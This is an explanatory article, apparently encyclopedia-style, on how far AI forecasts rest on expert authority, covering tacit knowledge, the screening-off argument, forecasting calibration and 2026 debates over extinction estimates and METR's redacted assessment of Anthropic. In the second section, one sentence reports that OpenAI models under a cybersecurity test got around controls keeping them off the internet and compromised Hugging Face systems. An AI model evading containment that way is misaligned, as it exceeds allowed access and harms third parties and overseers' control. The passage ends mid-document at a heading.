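# Relying on Expert Authority in Predictions about AI

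## What it means for a prediction to rest on expert authority

Expert authority is the part of a prediction's support that comes from the standing or judgement of the person making it rather than from stated reasons. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) lists it among the methods of AI prediction. Since the 1950s, people have predicted when machines will match human thinking. Some support their predictions with a model or a measured trend that anyone can examine. Others offer little besides their own experience. They name a date or a probability, and listeners who accept it do so because of who is speaking. The term is neutral. A prediction with no other support may still come from excellent judgement, but the listener cannot examine that judgement.

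A prediction of this kind reached a very large public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote on X that AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, describe a surge of attention to AI risk in the following days. The surge was partly due to a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of matching an AI model's behaviour and aims to what people want. Hubinger agreed that AI could kill all humans. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, as quoted in Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence,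 meaning AI far more capable than people. GDN Online reported that he called the risk from existing models low and was worried about AI that would soon improve itself. He did not explain how such systems might wipe out humanity.

A listener who sets aside Hubinger's position and judgement still has arguments and evidence to consider. Goedecke points out in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that researchers have written about AI and extinction since the mid-2000s. Hubinger had also earlier published an essay, listed in AISTR's *Newsletter 20*, which argues that alignment remains unsolved even though current models behave fairly well. The public record also includes incidents such as one in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company.

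Hubinger used his own judgement to get from the shared evidence to "more than 10%". The fact that alignment is unsolved is compatible with both a 2% risk and a 50% risk. The incidents do not settle the number either, because informed people read them differently. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* contrasts Coxon and Hubinger, to whom the break-ins look like early signs of a catastrophe, with security specialists who see a faster version of a problem they have fought for decades.

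Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, argued that it would be reckless not to take people inside the AI companies seriously, because they see models the public has not seen. The software engineer Jake Gold (2026) disagreed. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold complained that the public hears an expert estimate where there are only "subjective credences built mostly from priors and judgment", or personal degrees of belief. The complaint applies to reassuring estimates too. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, put the probability of complete extinction at "so low it isn't worth discussing". Lambert gave reasons to doubt that AI will improve itself explosively, including the human bottlenecks in building models, but did not derive a probability near zero.

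### Six ways to support a prediction

Armstrong and Sotala sorted AI predictions into six categories by the method behind them. A causal model works from causes to results, as when a physicist uses the masses and speeds of two colliding balls to compute where they will go. A non-causal model continues a pattern without explaining it. Their example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The outside view places a case in a class of similar cases and expects it to behave as they did. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, for example, saw exponential growth in many areas of computing, put AI in the same class, and expected it to grow the same way. Philosophical arguments reason from general principles. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, for instance, argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth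 of its own Gödel sentence, a true statement that the machine's rules cannot prove.

The two remaining methods rely on a person's authority. The classic case of expert authority is the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which introduced the term "artificial intelligence". The workshop's four organisers, among them Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged that the plan rested mainly on the organisers' own expertise. Non-expert authority is the same kind of support from someone without the relevant expertise, such as a famous physicist who predicts when human-level AI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala expect such people to do no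 better than anyone else, however distinguished they are in their own field.

Armstrong and Sotala argue that an expert's status should count because expertise may give people "insights that cannot be fully captured in their arguments", so the listener has to trust their judgement. In their 2014 paper, Armstrong and colleagues rename the method "expert judgement" and observe that many arguments by AI experts are logically incomplete. A premise is open to dispute, or a deduction is loose, and the expert uses judgement to fill the gap. They think that in a field this difficult, judgement formed over years of related work may be the best tool available, and that outsiders should not confidently reject it out of hand.

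Authority is a matter of degree, since gaps can be large or small. At one extreme, an expert simply announces a prediction, and critics have nothing to refine. Most predictions mix several methods. Kurzweil's "Law of Time and Chaos", which forecasts the date of a technological "Singularity", uses the outside view to group biological evolution with computing, adds a causal model, and takes Moore's law as an input. Yet Armstrong and Sotala observe that the main evidence for the Law's accuracy is Kurzweil's expertise. The amount of explicit method in a prediction is therefore a poor guide to how much it depends on its author.

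### Where the judgement hides: Moore's law, therefore AI

A common type of forecast says that computers keep getting faster at a known rate, so human-level AI will arrive in year X. Human-level AI here means a machine with cognitive performance comparable to a human's. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The computing power that a given sum of money buys has doubled at a steady pace for decades.
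2. It will go on doubling at that pace until year X.
3. The human brain performs roughly N operations per second, a level that affordable computers will reach in year X if the doubling continues.
4. Once computers reach N operations per second, human-level AI will follow.

Premise 1 is a matter of record. Premise 2 is trend extrapolation, which means forecasting that a measured trend will continue without explaining its causes. It may fail, but a listener can probe it. Armstrong and Sotala did so by imagining that history had gone somewhat differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. Moore's law seemed to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophes. Premise 3 combines arithmetic with an estimate from neuroscience. The estimate may be badly off, but other people can redo it.

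Premise 4 is the only one that rests on judgement alone. When Armstrong and Sotala wrote, nobody could measure how much computing power human-level AI requires, or tell whether any amount would be enough. An expert who asserts premise 4 is asking for trust, and Armstrong and colleagues single out this step as the one where "the expert's judgement is crucial". Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress that comes reliably from hard work and money, from "insight", progress that depends on new ideas. Premise 4 also assumes that grind is enough once the hardware exists, and they found that forecasters often give no argument for this.

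The arithmetic makes the forecast look more certain than it is. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, or twenty years, so an expert who sets the required level a thousand times too low predicts a date twenty years too early. If new ideas are also necessary, the calculation can't give a date. Competent people have held very different versions of premise 4. The IBM 701, a leading computer of the Dartmouth period, had 73,728 bits of memory. Anyone who expected AI from machines like that was assuming that most of the brain's processing is unnecessary, while later forecasters took the brain's full capacity as their target.

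### Imagining a different author

Armstrong and Sotala propose a simple test for predictions by non-experts. Ideally, the reader would assess the prediction without knowing who wrote it. Failing that, the reader can imagine that it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, the investor Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, and ask whether it seems more or less convincing. The reader has succeeded when changing the author makes no difference. The 2014 paper adds the psychological reason for the test, which is the halo effect, the tendency to assume that a person who is impressive in one respect is impressive in others.

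They apply the test to non-experts because a non-expert's opinion carries no weight of its own. A journalist or a historian can still produce a good model of AI progress, but it has to be judged on its content alone, and the author's standing can't make up for a weak premise. They allow experts some leeway, since training and experience might have given an expert a sound but unstated reason for the premise. Requiring that an expert's name make no difference would ignore that information.

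The exercise is still useful for an expert's prediction, because the drop in a reader's confidence when the name changes measures how much of that confidence came from the name. Under the Archbishop's signature, premises 1 to 3 of the Moore's law argument would lose little credibility, because the reader can check them elsewhere, but premise 4 would lose nearly all of it. Hubinger's essay on why alignment is hard would keep whatever force its arguments have, while the bare figure of more than 10% would carry no more weight than a stranger's opinion.

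### The vocabulary of forecasting

Hubinger's estimate is a probability forecast, which gives the likelihood of an event within a stated period. It is imprecise, because "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 60%. Resolution means settling a forecast question as true or false, or at a measured value, by a rule fixed in advance. This question would resolve as false in September 2036 if humanity still exists then. This would not show that Hubinger was wrong, because a forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance expects it not to happen nine times out of ten.

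For this reason one forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, and assessors look at many together. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If someone gives a hundred different events a 10% chance and about ten occur, that person is well calibrated at 10%; if forty occur, the stated probabilities were much too low. A track record is a forecaster's results on questions that have resolved, so it can't exist where none have. To learn from a track record, a forecaster needs feedback, which means finding out soon and clearly whether earlier judgements were right. Weather forecasters get feedback every day. Armstrong and Sotala count feedback among the most important conditions for good expert performance, and note that most AI experts get none on their predictions of human-level AI.

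Some people have built long track records by answering hundreds of questions on politics, economics and technology in organised forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters are generalists chosen for their high measured accuracy in such tournaments. They may know little about AI when they start on a question about it, so the reason to listen to them is very different from the reason to listen to Hubinger.

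### Knowing AI, forecasting AI and showing one's reasons

Public argument about Hubinger's number mixed together three questions: whether he is an expert on AI, whether he is an expert at forecasting AI, and whether anyone can inspect his reasons. Gold's objections touch on all three. On the first, Gold notes that Hubinger finished college in 2019 and that people who make such claims often have narrow expertise in alignment, without broad experience of biology, infrastructure, government or the ways complex systems fail. The graduation date is weak evidence, because few people have worked on aligning large language models for longer. The narrowness matters more, because a forecast of extinction depends on how societies respond as well as on how models behave. Curi and colleagues urge deference on the basis of access to unreleased models, but that access helps only with knowledge of the models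 and doesn't supply the broader experience Gold describes.

Gold also says that no established field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI, whereas epidemiologists in the COVID debates could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms. This objection is about forecasting skill, so it would hold however much Hubinger knew about AI. Lambert grants that many insiders bet early on AI's progress and "have been right again and again" about its capabilities. But success at predicting what models will be able to do is limited evidence of skill at predicting whether they will kill everyone. Interconnects also describes an almost religious atmosphere inside the labs that, in Lambert's view, distorts people's sense of technical progress. If so, working in a lab gives insiders extra information but also biases how they interpret it.

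Expertise in AI does not guarantee accurate predictions about it, as two early cases show. The Dartmouth organisers had as good a claim to expertise as anyone, and some had built working computers or programming languages, yet the tasks they hoped to advance in a summer proved far harder than they expected. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, correctly predicted in 1965 that the optimism of the day would fade. Armstrong and colleagues stress that the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable than Dreyfus by every reasonable measure available at the time. Two cases cannot show, however, that outsiders forecast better in general.

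Gold's remaining charge, that the number comes from no data or model, concerns whether a listener can inspect the reasons for it. Hubinger has argued in public that alignment is unsolved, but he has not explained how he gets from there to a probability. Experts may leave out such a step because some of the evidence is confidential, as it is with unreleased models, or because a post on X has little room for a derivation. They may also be unable to supply it even with enough space and full permission, because part of what skilled people know is tacit knowledge, which they use successfully but cannot fully put into words.

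## Why experts know more than their arguments show

Suppose a researcher at an AI company says a new training method will stop working once models become ten times larger, and gives only one weak reason. The researcher may be drawing on tacit knowledge, an intuition about such methods that comes from years of training models. The researcher may have a complete argument that runs to forty pages and that only a specialist could follow. The argument may depend on experiments the company keeps confidential. Or the researcher may have only a strong feeling. A listener hears the same short statement in all four cases and often can't tell which one applies.

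The four cases call for different checks. Another specialist can go through a technical argument, and an outsider who promises secrecy can look at confidential results. Tacit knowledge can be checked only by how often the person turns out to be right. An unfounded feeling offers nothing to check, but it may seem just as well founded to the person who has it, so even sincere experts can't always tell which kind of claim they are making.

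### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others but usually can't say how they do it. Polanyi (1962) pointed out in *Tacit Knowing* that skills are similar, since someone can know how to ride a bicycle without being able to explain how they keep their balance.

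Physics partly explains how cyclists stay up. A cyclist leaning at an angle θ from the vertical at speed v balances by following a curve of radius r = v² / (g tan θ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At the same lean, doubling the speed makes the radius four times larger. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and a beginner who memorises it will still fall off.

Polanyi traced the difficulty of explaining what one knows to attention. A reader attends to the meaning of a sentence and relies on the letters without examining them. A reader who stares at the letters loses the meaning. Polanyi argued that people are uncertain or ignorant about whatever they know only by relying on it in this way. An expert who has to give reasons must likewise turn their attention to clues they relied on without examining, and may be unable to find them or may name the wrong ones.

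Michael Polanyi extended the idea of tacit knowledge to scientific discovery. According to *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, he thought that the informed guesses and hunches behind exploratory work cannot always be stated as propositions. This part of his thinking is the closest to AI forecasting, since a scientist who chooses a problem has to sense that a solution exists before anyone has found it. But famous discoveries are poor evidence of how often such hunches are right, because failed hunches leave few records.

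### The laser that nobody could build from papers

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist of science Harry Collins studied how tacit knowledge passed from one laboratory to another. His case was the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at ordinary atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970, and others tried to copy it. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were building one, and at five in North America that had helped pass the technique to Britain. He could tell whether a laboratory had acquired the knowledge by whether its laser worked.

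Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and the literature was already large. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. Collins later added in Changing Order (1985) that advice from a middleman who had never built the device was not enough either. A journalist who accurately repeats an expert's opinion is in much the same position, and can pass on the conclusion but not the skill that produced it.

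The people with working lasers did not fully understand them. One scientist had four mutually contradictory theories of how the device worked. A British group built what looked like an exact copy of a successful laser and gave up when they could not get it to work. A member of the original Canadian laboratory saw that another team's success depended on an electrical property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant. He said that he noticed it only because of his previous experience.

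Experts also passed on requirements that turned out to be false. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One team tried to follow these instructions and could not. But another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The suppliers were skilled but partly wrong about what their skill involved. Similarly, an AI expert can have good judgement and explain it badly. Refuting the explanation therefore does not refute the judgement, and the explanation may be false even when the expert has proven skill.

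Scientists sometimes withheld information deliberately. Nearly every laboratory told Collins that anyone could visit, but some scientists answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything, knowing that a visitor would not think to ask about many important details. One admitted to telling "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Scientists admitted to this tactic only when Collins asked them detailed technical questions. A visitor who knew less about lasers could not have told whether a host was unable or unwilling to explain something.

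Collins described a case similar to the laser in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000). Scientists in the West took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, partly because they lacked the tacit knowledge needed to make them.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In Tacit and Explicit Knowledge (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds by the reason it stays unspoken. Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words but hasn't been, perhaps because the people who have it want to keep it secret or don't realise that the listener lacks it. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, as with cycling. Scientists may be able to describe what the body does, but people can't learn the skill from the description. Collective tacit knowledge, of which language is the usual example, exists in a community, and people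 acquire it by taking part. Taber (2013), reviewing the book, reports that Collins compares individuals to parasites that feed on this shared store. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins said that science is "more about learning a language or culture" than about transmitting separate pieces of information.

AI forecasting needs no bodily skill, so somatic knowledge matters little to it, but relational knowledge matters a good deal because other people can often recover it. Armstrong and colleagues recommend that critics reconstruct the hidden assumptions in a prediction, including any that its author never consciously used. They do this for Lucas's Gödel argument against AI, which works only if a real computer program is more like a logically all-knowing formal system than like a person, who is often inconsistent and copes anyway. Stating that assumption narrows the dispute and makes it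 easier to see whose expertise is relevant.

Collective knowledge is harder to separate from collective error. A newcomer to an AI lab picks up a sense of which ideas are promising from working with colleagues, and may pick up their enthusiasms the same way. If the atmosphere inside the labs distorts judgement, as Lambert believes, a researcher could absorb that distortion and mistake it for expertise.

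### How experts recognise a situation

The psychologist Gary Klein studied tacit knowledge in people who had to decide within seconds. In the 1980s, he and his colleagues interviewed experienced fireground commanders, who direct crews at a fire, about difficult decisions. The researchers had expected the commanders to compare two options, but most of the time the commanders had considered only one.

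In Klein's explanation, which he called recognition-primed decision making, the commander first recognises a fire as a familiar type. This brings to mind which cues to watch, what should happen next, which goals are realistic and what action usually works. The commander imagines carrying out that action in this particular building and gives the order if it seems to work. Otherwise, the commander changes the plan or imagines the next one that comes to mind. When something unexpected happens, the commander has to work out again what kind of fire it is.

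Klein's Sources of Power (1998) describes a lieutenant who led a crew into a house with what seemed to be a small kitchen fire. When they sprayed water on the fire, it did not respond as it should have. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards the floor collapsed, because the main fire had been burning in the basement beneath them. The lieutenant attributed the decision to a sixth sense, but Klein identified the actual cues by asking questions. The living room had been too hot for a kitchen fire of that size, and too quiet, because the floor muffled the flames below. Even experts who judge correctly may be wrong about how they did it, though a skilled interviewer can sometimes recover part of their actual reasoning.

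A researcher's sense of which AI methods will scale, or keep improving with more computing power, could work the same way. Someone who has trained hundreds of models has seen techniques that help small models but not large ones, and apparent gains that vanish once the comparison method is tuned just as carefully. A new technique may remind the researcher of those failures before they can say why. But the commander sees within minutes whether a fire is behaving as expected, while the researcher gets quick results only from small experiments. The largest training runs are too few to provide much practice. Klein and Daniel Kahneman later described the conditions under which experience makes such intuitions reliable.

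Researchers have made some of this feel explicit. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured how language models improve with size and found a pattern known as a scaling law. Given enough data and training, a model's error in predicting text was proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of adjustable values in the model. Each doubling of N cut the error by about 5%. Other researchers can check this relationship. The law does not specify which untested methods will follow a similar pattern, or what a model with a lower error will be able to do.

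Forecasters can also include judgement in a forecast as a number. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast AI progress partly by extrapolating "research taste", roughly the ability to choose experiments worth running. In one version of their model, AI systems in September 2026 typically had the taste of a median human researcher. Putting taste on a scale lets them calculate dates from it and others see how the dates change when the number changes, but it does not explain what good taste consists of or how anyone would recognise it in a machine.

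### Reasons that outsiders cannot use

Experts can state many of their reasons in full, but outsiders still can't assess them. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives the example of a statistician who judges whether someone has manipulated an analysis to produce a significant result. The statistician can write down every step of that judgment, but a reader needs training to see whether the steps are right. Lack of time has a similar effect. A scientist who becomes a chief executive may still be able to understand the company's research but be too busy to go through it.

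Nguyen argues that asking such experts to explain themselves in simpler terms can damage their expertise. Many of an expert's real reasons are inaccessible to outsiders because they are technical or tacit, like the reasons behind a paediatrician's judgement, made at a glance, that a baby is ill. An expert who must satisfy outsiders therefore has to find other reasons, and looking for them affects what the expert says and does.

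The mildest effect is deception, which the philosopher Onora O'Neill had already described. The expert acts on trained judgement and invents an acceptable justification afterwards. Nguyen adds two effects that are more intrusive, limitation and guidance. He illustrates them with the National Endowment for the Arts, the American arts funding agency, which members of Congress criticised because plays it had funded sold few tickets. Under limitation, the agency would consider only plays likely to sell reasonably well, but would still pick the best of them on artistic grounds. Under guidance, it would start to choose plays for their ticket sales, so the public measure would replace the expert's judgement.

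AI forecasters face a similar temptation. It is easier to show a journalist or a legislator a rising trend in benchmark scores than to defend a suspicion that the benchmark doesn't measure what matters. A forecaster might publish the trend despite privately distrusting it, or make only the forecasts that such trends can support. Eventually the forecaster might believe that the trend is the best guide available.

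Nguyen still sees value in scrutinizing experts, because secrecy also protects bias and corruption, but he sees no painless way to balance trust against transparency. His argument also applies less well to forecasts than to medicine. A surgeon's skill helps patients even if nobody can explain it, but a warning about AI does little good unless people believe it, so the expert who gives it has more reason to explain it publicly. Experts can also open their work only to other experts, which Nguyen considers less intrusive than opening it to everyone. This also suits confidential evidence.

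### Evidence behind redactions

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had this kind of access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published text. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended on what was removed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

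METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concluded that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. That matches METR's guess if the 80% is measured on a multiplicative scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. In forecasts Lifland and colleagues had made less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was below 4% even under their most aggressive model.

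Lifland and colleagues moved their dates substantially earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously put a 50% chance on a "Superhuman AI Researcher" before 2029. This is, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. After the update, every author expected it in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They said METR's assessment contributed most to the change. Anyone who adopts their new date because of that assessment is trusting their model, METR's reading of the evidence, and Anthropic's account of what it could not publish.

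Outside reviewers can still discover what a company leaves out. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was able to read and which put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate on the central estimate but did not show how close it was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk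 from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Researchers with access to the redacted evidence still had to use judgement to interpret it. METR reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain about it. An insider may therefore be truthful in citing confidential data that falls well short of establishing the prediction. The listener has to trust both that the evidence exists and that the insider has interpreted it well.

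### How much of the unstated part is noise

Experts may also fill that gap with something other than knowledge. Before the first TEA laser worked, its builders had received written and verbal assurances that the principle could not possibly succeed. That mistake came to light because the laser worked. "Man versus Model of Man", a 1970 study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, suggests that the everyday judgements of competent experts also contain errors.

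Goldberg used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists, some of them trainees, on 861 psychiatric patients. Each clinician judged how likely a patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, a milder category in the psychiatry of the time. They worked from the patient's scores on eleven scales of a standard personality questionnaire. Goldberg then wrote a formula for each clinician:

predicted judgement = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₁x₁₁

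The x's are the patient's eleven scores. Goldberg chose the weights, the b's, so that the formula matched that clinician's judgements as closely as possible. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses at this stage, so each formula was a simplified copy of one clinician's judgement. It could not capture the subtle combinations of scores that a clinician might notice.

Goldberg found that the formulas matched the actual diagnoses slightly better than the clinicians they were modeled on. The average correlation was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the clinicians, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Both correlations are low, but if the clinicians' unstated insight had helped much, the formulas, which left it out, should have done worse.

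A clinician's judgement consists of the part the formula reproduces and a remainder. The remainder contains any insight the formula misses, along with the effects of tiredness, distraction and mood, which make the same person judge the same case differently on different days. Suppose the formula's correlation with the clinician's judgements is R, and its correlation with the truth is r. The clinician does better than the formula only if the remainder's correlation with the truth exceeds r × √((1 − R) / (1 + R)). If R were 0.8, the square root would be one third, and with Goldberg's average r of 0.31 the remainder would need a correlation of about 0.10. The clinicians' own average correlation with the truth, 0.28, would imply that the remainder's was only about 0.05. On those assumptions the remainder contained a little knowledge, but also enough noise to make the clinicians less accurate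 than the formula.

An AI expert who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe today might have said 6% or 15% last week from the same evidence. If so, people who credit experience for everything the expert's arguments leave unexplained are partly deferring to random variation. The expert might even predict better by writing down a few considerations, fixing their weights, and sticking to the result.

Defenders of expert judgement reply that the formula could not have existed without experts. Psychologists had designed the questionnaire and chosen which of its scales to use, and the clinicians' judgements determined whether a high score on each scale counted for or against psychosis. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan strengthened this point in 1974, when they applied random weights to the same data, keeping only the direction of each scale. These formulas reached an average correlation of 0.30, almost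 as high as Goldberg's. The exact weights hardly mattered, so most of the useful expertise lay in knowing which scales to use and whether a high score on each counted for or against psychosis.

The clinicians also had little opportunity to use tacit perception, because they saw only eleven numbers and never met the patient. Klein's lieutenant was standing in the house and could notice an odd silence that nobody would have put on a list. AI forecasters have no agreed list of signs either. They disagree about whether benchmark scores, spending on computers or the share of research that AI performs is the best sign of what will come, and a formula cannot settle that. Goldberg could measure the value of what his clinicians left unsaid because he had 861 diagnoses to compare with their judgements. Human-level AI has no such outcomes yet, so nobody can say how much of an expert's unexplained estimate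 is insight and how much is noise.

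## Whether a stated argument makes the speaker's standing irrelevant

When an expert writes out a full argument, a reader has two pieces of evidence, the argument and the fact that the expert believes it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk and human reasoning, claimed in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) that someone who fully knows the argument can learn very little more from the expert's standing. The title uses a term from probability theory. One piece of evidence screens off another when the second adds nothing for someone who already has the first.

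In Yudkowsky's example, Arthur hears a surprising claim about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and thinks it 90% likely. He gives only a 10% chance to an equally surprising claim from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. Barry and Charles then present equally good, full technical cases, and the references check out, so Barry's claim is now at best slightly more plausible than Charles's. Equal credentials do much less to make up for a difference between arguments. If David has argued well for a claim in physics and Ernie badly, David's claim remains far more plausible after Arthur learns that they have the same credentials.

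Yudkowsky explains this by the order of causes. If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts believe it because they find those arguments. Truth affects the quality of the argument, which in turn affects the expert's belief. He compares this to a sprinkler that runs during 10% of the night, and that makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time when it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should give a slippery pavement a 9% chance. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. For arguments and experts, the matching equation is

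P(true | argument, expert's belief) = P(true | argument)

where the bar means "given". The equation holds if the argument is the only link between the truth and the expert's belief. The argument therefore has to include every step the expert took and everything the expert relied on, including the word of other authorities. The listener also has to be able to judge how good it is.

### How much an endorsement adds

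A listener can combine the two pieces of evidence with a version of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the argument × likelihood ratio of the expert's endorsement given the argument

A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing some evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Because the last factor is calculated "given the argument", it measures only what the endorsement adds once the listener has taken the argument into account.

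Suppose a researcher argues that a new training method will stop working on larger models, and a listener starts with even odds that the claim is true. An argument this good is twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false, so the odds become 2 to 1, or 67%. The researcher has also seen confidential experiments and, among claims with equally good arguments, endorses 60% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. The endorsement therefore triples the odds to 6 to 1, or about 86%. A researcher who knew nothing beyond the stated argument would endorse true and false claims at the same rate. That endorsement would leave the probability at 67%, which is what it means for the argument to screen off the endorsement.

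A listener who has heard the argument can easily go wrong by giving the endorsement the same weight it had before. Suppose strong arguments exist for 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, and the researcher, who has no other information, endorses 90% of claims with a strong argument and 10% of the rest. The researcher will then endorse 74% of true claims and 42% of false ones. For a listener who starts at even odds and hears only the endorsement, it multiplies the odds by about 1.76, which makes the claim 64% likely. If the listener then hears the argument and finds it strong, the probability rises to 67%. Multiplying the odds by both 1.76 and 2 (the ratio of 80% to 40%) would give 78%, but this counts the argument twice. If the argument proves weak, the probability falls to 25% despite the endorsement, so the argument is well worth hearing even from a trusted source.

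### When the expert's view still counts

An argument does not screen off the expert's authority if the expert has tacit or confidential evidence that the argument leaves out. The expert's belief also reflects that evidence, so it remains evidence about the truth even after we hear the argument. For instance, METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up draws on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

The missing evidence may also count against the argument. Yudkowsky concedes that a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and that hearing the evidence a speaker did consider doesn't make up for this. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example from the early and mid-2000s, when some writers argued for a fast take-off, a very rapid transition to AI far more powerful than people, without addressing many possible arguments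 for a slower transition. When other writers later published such arguments, a number of people became more sympathetic to a slow take-off. An earlier reader could therefore have fully understood the case for a fast take-off and still overrated it.

Screening off also fails when the listener cannot judge the argument. Yudkowsky says a technical case is just "mystical syllables" to such a listener. In the example above, someone who could not tell a strong argument from a weak one would learn nothing from hearing it, and the endorsement would keep its full value of 1.76. Most listeners can follow the argument but may misjudge a step, so the expert's endorsement is still some evidence that the step is sound.

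Yudkowsky accepts that judging a step in an argument may take intuitions that come only with decades of experience. He would give a statement about probability slightly more credence if it came from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote a well-known book on the subject, than if he had made it himself. He also found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and the algebra was enough to show that Jaynes was wrong. AI forecasts can seldom be checked this way, least of all at the step from faster computers to human-level AI.

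### Experts who take each other's word

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that nobody can escape this kind of reliance. A layperson may be unable to carry out an expert's inquiry, assess the resulting evidence, or even understand it. Hardwig thinks the layperson can still rationally believe the conclusion if they have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for it. He adds that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself", since people who insisted on judging everything themselves would end up with crude and badly tested beliefs.

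Experts are in the same position within their own fields. Hardwig's example is a physics experiment from the early 1980s on short-lived "charmed" particles, in which no single person had the whole argument. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then divided up the analysis, measuring 300,000 events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. The article had 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require.

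Hardwig points out that most footnotes citing other work are appeals to authority. This makes Yudkowsky's condition hard to meet outside mathematics, because a long empirical argument contains premises that its author took on trust. For instance, the latest forecasts by Lifland and colleagues rely partly on trust in METR and, through METR, in Anthropic.

Hardwig went further and claimed that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for what the expert believes, so the case for a claim is no stronger after a layperson discovers that an expert has evidence for it. Ben Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts Hardwig's point about how experts depend on each other but rejects this further claim. The formula supports Almassi. Learning that an expert has evidence strengthens the layperson's own evidence, even though the expert's stays the same, so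 an endorsement worth 3 should raise the layperson's confidence.

### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

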